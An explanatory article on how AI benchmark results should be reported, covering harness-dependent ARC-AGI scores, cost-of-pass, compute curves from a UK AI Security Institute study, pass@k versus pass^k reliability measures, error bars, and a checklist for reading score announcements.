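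| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

For o3 in 2024, the expensive run had the better score. For GPT-6 Astra, every run with the adapter scored higher and cost less than every run without it. The most expensive run of all scored 35.2%. (All of these runs cost more than $10,000, the most that ARC Prize allows for a single run in its testing policy.)

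The two harnesses soon led to another mismatched comparison. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that Astra's 99.9% with the adapter had circulated alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The Next Web's own coverage had also paired the two figures. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, still about eight times Sol's score, so the mismatch exaggerated a real improvement.

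### Where the scores stand now

By November 20, 2026, several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the version that o3 took in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The level that made o3 famous has also become cheap to reach. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists Claude Opus 4.8 at low effort with 88.0% for $0.67 per task, well below the $5 that ARC Prize paid people. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, where the released o3 had scored under 3%.

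On ARC-AGI-3 the leader depends on the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the standard scores that are missing from ARC Prize's main results table:

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The three models score within three points of one another with the adapter but are more than 30 points apart on the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, where the winning systems can run offline, the best entries scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3.

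## What a score report should state

ARC Prize has required a cost figure beside every score since December 2024, when one of o3's two runs on the same puzzles used about 172 times as much compute as the other. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues had already argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that ranking by accuracy alone rewards spending, because accuracy keeps rising with retries, with no obvious limit. Their example was AlphaCode, a DeepMind programming system that solved almost no problems on the first try, but over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

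The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by some of the same researchers, lists cost next to accuracy for AI agents. In one comparison, two agents differed by only two points in accuracy, but one cost nine times as much as the other, a difference that a buyer could not have seen from accuracy alone.

Cost-of-pass combines the two columns by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. The result is the average total cost of repeating attempts until one succeeds. Suppose model A costs $0.10 per attempt and is right 20% of the time, while model B costs $0.60 and is right 90% of the time. A's cost-of-pass is $0.50 and B's is $0.67, so right answers cost less from A despite its much lower pass@1.

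That result assumes that checking an answer costs nothing. A needs five attempts on average and B needs 1.1, so if each check costs $0.10, A's total rises to $1.00 and B's to $0.78, making B cheaper. If nobody can check the answers, the user doesn't know when to stop retrying and can't buy a correct answer at the price that cost-of-pass gives.

Cost-of-pass also has to be calculated separately for each question. If A always solves the same fifth of the questions and never solves the others, its cost-of-pass is $0.10 on each question it can solve and infinite on the rest, so the $0.50 average doesn't match the cost for any question.

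### Compute curves

A score reported with the compute used to get it still describes only one setting. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*) argued that single numbers hide trends in both capability and safety. He said evaluators should publish compute curves, which plot the score against the tokens, money or time spent per task.

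*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has the most thorough set of such curves. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The paper tested six models on five benchmarks, using three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. Every model had the same simple setup, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, automatic summaries of old material when the history grew too long, and up to 999 submissions per run. Each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether each submission was correct and five without. The paper also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks.

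They then compared the score at each benchmark's usual budget with the score at the larger one. Where published budgets vary, the gain in this table starts from the top of the range:

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Tested budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
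| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the gain is equal to between one and two of them. On HealthBench, the scores of all six models leveled off within the usual budget.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, reports a larger gain for software: raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. AISI does not specify whether this means percentage points. The table shows almost no gain on the same two benchmarks because it starts from the most generous published budgets, while 1 million tokens is near the low end. For TerminalBench, the low end is arguably the fairer starting point. Its time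 limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, but the median is 15 minutes, so most tasks get far fewer than 7.3 million tokens.

The cybersecurity results matter more for policy. AISI estimates a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, the horizon on short hacking exercises was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend in time horizons among models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A regulator who tested only at 2.5 million tokens would therefore underestimate both what the models can do and how fast they are improving.

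AISI explains this by noting that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a recorded failure may only mean that the tokens ran out. "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

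Low budgets affect other benchmarks too. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, each agent run costs at most a few dollars, while the same task would take a person hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labor. This example comes from joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. The post suggests running a model until its score levels off or until it has cost more than a person would.

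A score can mislead in either direction. Grok 3 looked better against its rivals when scored by majority vote than when scored on single answers, and a tight token limit can make a model look safer than it is.

### How much of the gain a user would get

The AISI study shares some of pass@k's weakness because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submission was correct, even in runs where the model received no feedback. In those runs, the correct submission could be identified only by checking the answer key.

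Feedback changes the results most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 without that feedback. Gains continued for 12 or 13 submissions, most of them short attempts at an answer. The researchers had removed multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing, but a model that can keep trying after being told a dozen times that it is wrong still has an advantage that real exams don't allow.

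McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of this by rescoring the no-feedback runs on only the first or last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Scores did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models kept their correct solutions. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose which submission to score recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

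A small language model graded the HealthBench answers, and its scores differed from those of two stronger graders by more than 0.2, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, in about a third of cases. The study kept each run's best score, and choosing the highest of several noisy scores favors the ones that are too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they were about equally often too high and too low, but that applies to an average, not to the highest score. Some of the 14.2-point gain from resubmitting on HealthBench may therefore come from grading errors.

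The objection is weakest for cybersecurity, because an attacker trying to steal a file can see whether the theft worked. Safety testers therefore have good reason to count the high-budget scores.

McFadyen and colleagues also ran a fairer version of pass@k, comparing one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens, split equally. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short runs together solved 60.6% of the questions, while the single long run solved 41.7%. On FrontierMath, the difference was under three points, and the three newest models tested on it did worse with the ten short runs. Ordinary pass@10 can never be lower than pass@1, because it gives the model ten times the compute.

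### Reading a curve

Most leaderboards compare models at a fixed token budget. This is fine once scores have leveled off, but it can hide large differences when scores would still rise with more tokens. With 10 million tokens each, every model fails to finish The Last Ones, so all of them look equally incapable.

The alternative is to compare how many tokens models need to reach a fixed score. This separates a model that finishes the attack with 30 million tokens from one that needs 90 million, but it gives no number for a model that never finishes. It would capture all progress if newer models only did the same work with fewer tokens, but McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mostly solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, newer models did not use significantly fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. Neither comparison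 can replace the whole curve.

Sometimes two points are enough to rank two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra scored higher in less time, so at those settings the ranking doesn't depend on how much a user values time.

### Objections to cost and compute figures

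The obvious objection to curves is their cost. The newsletter Signal to Noise quotes Noam Brown's own estimate that measuring a model at $1 million of computation per problem could cost billions of dollars for each release. At $1 million per attempt, 24 attempts at each of 200 problems would cost $4.8 billion.

Useful curves can stop far short of that. McFadyen and colleagues list a cap of $60 per run for AISI's hacking exercises, at budgets of up to 50 million tokens. Five runs on each of the 71 exercises would then cost at most $21,300 per model. Evaluators can also get every point on the curve from one set of long runs by recording when each task was solved. However, a model that knew it had only a tenth of the tokens might have worked differently. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs, which would save more money if it works.

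Another objection is that tokens are not a common unit. Models divide the same text into tokens differently, and evaluators differ in which tokens they count. An agent rereads its history at every step, so its input can far exceed its output. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens for a run through the company's set of tests. Counting the input raises the total about a hundredfold.

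Reporting the cost in dollars solves that problem, but prices change. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. The price of cached input, which the model has already processed once, fell from $1 to $0.40 per million tokens. Caching can matter more than the list price. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the 28.3 billion input tokens would cost about $226,000 with no caching and about $4,500 if the 98% cache discount applied to all of them.

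If an evaluator reports input, cached and output tokens separately, along with the prices and the date, anyone can recalculate the cost later. Time per task is also worth reporting for users who are waiting for the answer, though it depends on how busy the provider's machines are.

### Error bars

Pass@k is a poor basis for error bars when k is close to the number of samples. With ten samples per question, the estimated pass@10 on each question is either 0 or 100%, and one lucky correct answer is enough to make it 100%.

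A Bayesian evaluator estimates p, the chance that one sample is right, and keeps track of how uncertain the estimate is. The simplest version starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then updates on the results. After c right answers in n samples, the average of the updated distribution is

(c + 1) / (n + 2).

With no right answers in ten samples, this estimate is 8%. One lucky right answer raises it to 17%, an increase of about 8 points, whereas it raised pass@10 by 100 points. With eight right answers in ten, the estimate is 75%, and there is a 95% probability that p lies between about 48% and 94%.

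This method usually won't change a ranking. If every model gets the same number of samples, each additional right answer adds the same amount to the estimate, so the models rank in the same order as on pass@1. The benefit to readers is the interval, which shows whether the order is meaningful. Researchers who want to know whether a model can ever reach a right answer still need pass@k, or something like it, with many more samples than k.

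More samples per question cannot make up for having few questions. Suppose a model always solves 24 of an exam's 30 questions and never solves the other six. It will score 80% on every run, but as an estimate of its score on similar questions, that 80% has a standard error of 7.3 points. A report should state whether its error bars cover only variation between runs or also the choice of questions.

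### Succeeding every time

A company that gives an agent the same task every day wants it to succeed every time. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which researchers call pass^k, is p^k. For a model that succeeds on 90% of attempts, pass^8 is 43%, while pass@8 is above 99.99%.

The all-k rule and pass@k favor different models. Model X from the first section, which has a 45% chance on every question, has a pass@8 of 99% and an all-8 score of 0.2%. Model Y, which always solves the same 60% of the questions, scores 60% on both.

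Google DeepMind released a benchmark built around this idea on November 24, 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 easy questions in text and images, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. To pass a family on the main measure, family pass^4, a model must answer all four variants correctly across repeated attempts.

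The top five of the 18 models tested scored 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on the lenient measure, family pass@4. On the strict measure, family pass^4, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the leader. Across all 18 models, strict scores were 7.6 to 80.1 points lower than lenient scores.

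These scores probably overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong in at least one of four attempts, and only if the failure would look absurd. The gap between the two measures still shows that the leading models can solve nearly all of these questions but sometimes get them wrong.

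Extra compute fixes only some errors. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with those than with text and symbols. The remaining errors also add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will fail slightly more often than it succeeds when a task needs 23 correct steps in a row.

The exam's error bars follow good practice. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), the researchers computed them by redrawing whole families of question variants at random 10,000 times. Redrawing single questions would have treated four variants of one puzzle as independent evidence and made the result look more certain than it was.

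### A checklist, and how recent announcements compare

A reader needs these facts to interpret a score:

- the scoring rule and the value of k
- how the evaluator picked the submitted answer, and whether the selector knew the right one
- tokens and cost per task, with prices and date
- pass@1 next to any score that uses several samples
- rivals' scores under the same rule, with the same tools and questions
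- error bars, and what they cover

Few sources report all of this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 papers, company documents and leaderboards that report results on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 69% omitted the token budget, 56% the number of runs per task, and 46% the number of submissions allowed. A cost cap was missing from 93%, though some evaluators may not have set one. Reporting varies even within a single document. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview gave the token limit, time limit, number of submissions and number of runs for TerminalBench, but none of these for SWE-Bench Pro.

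Cost reporting has improved more than any other part of score reporting, though not everywhere. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement opens with scores of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a hacking benchmark, without giving any costs alongside them. Further down, it gives the time per task for OSWorld 2.0.

OpenAI included cost in its comparisons for GPT-6.2. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. The two would look interchangeable on accuracy alone, but most buyers can use the cost to choose between them.

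Independent testers also report cost and time. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting 65 points on its index of several benchmarks, the top score among 74 models. The same page lists a cost of $26.54 per task, the highest of the 73 models with a listed cost, and a time of 44 minutes per task.

It is still difficult to test rival models under the same conditions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. It also disclosed that Fable's results leave out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. The two scores therefore cover different sets of tasks, and the lead could be somewhat larger or smaller on a common set. The nine tasks are much less likely to account for the twentyfold difference in cost.
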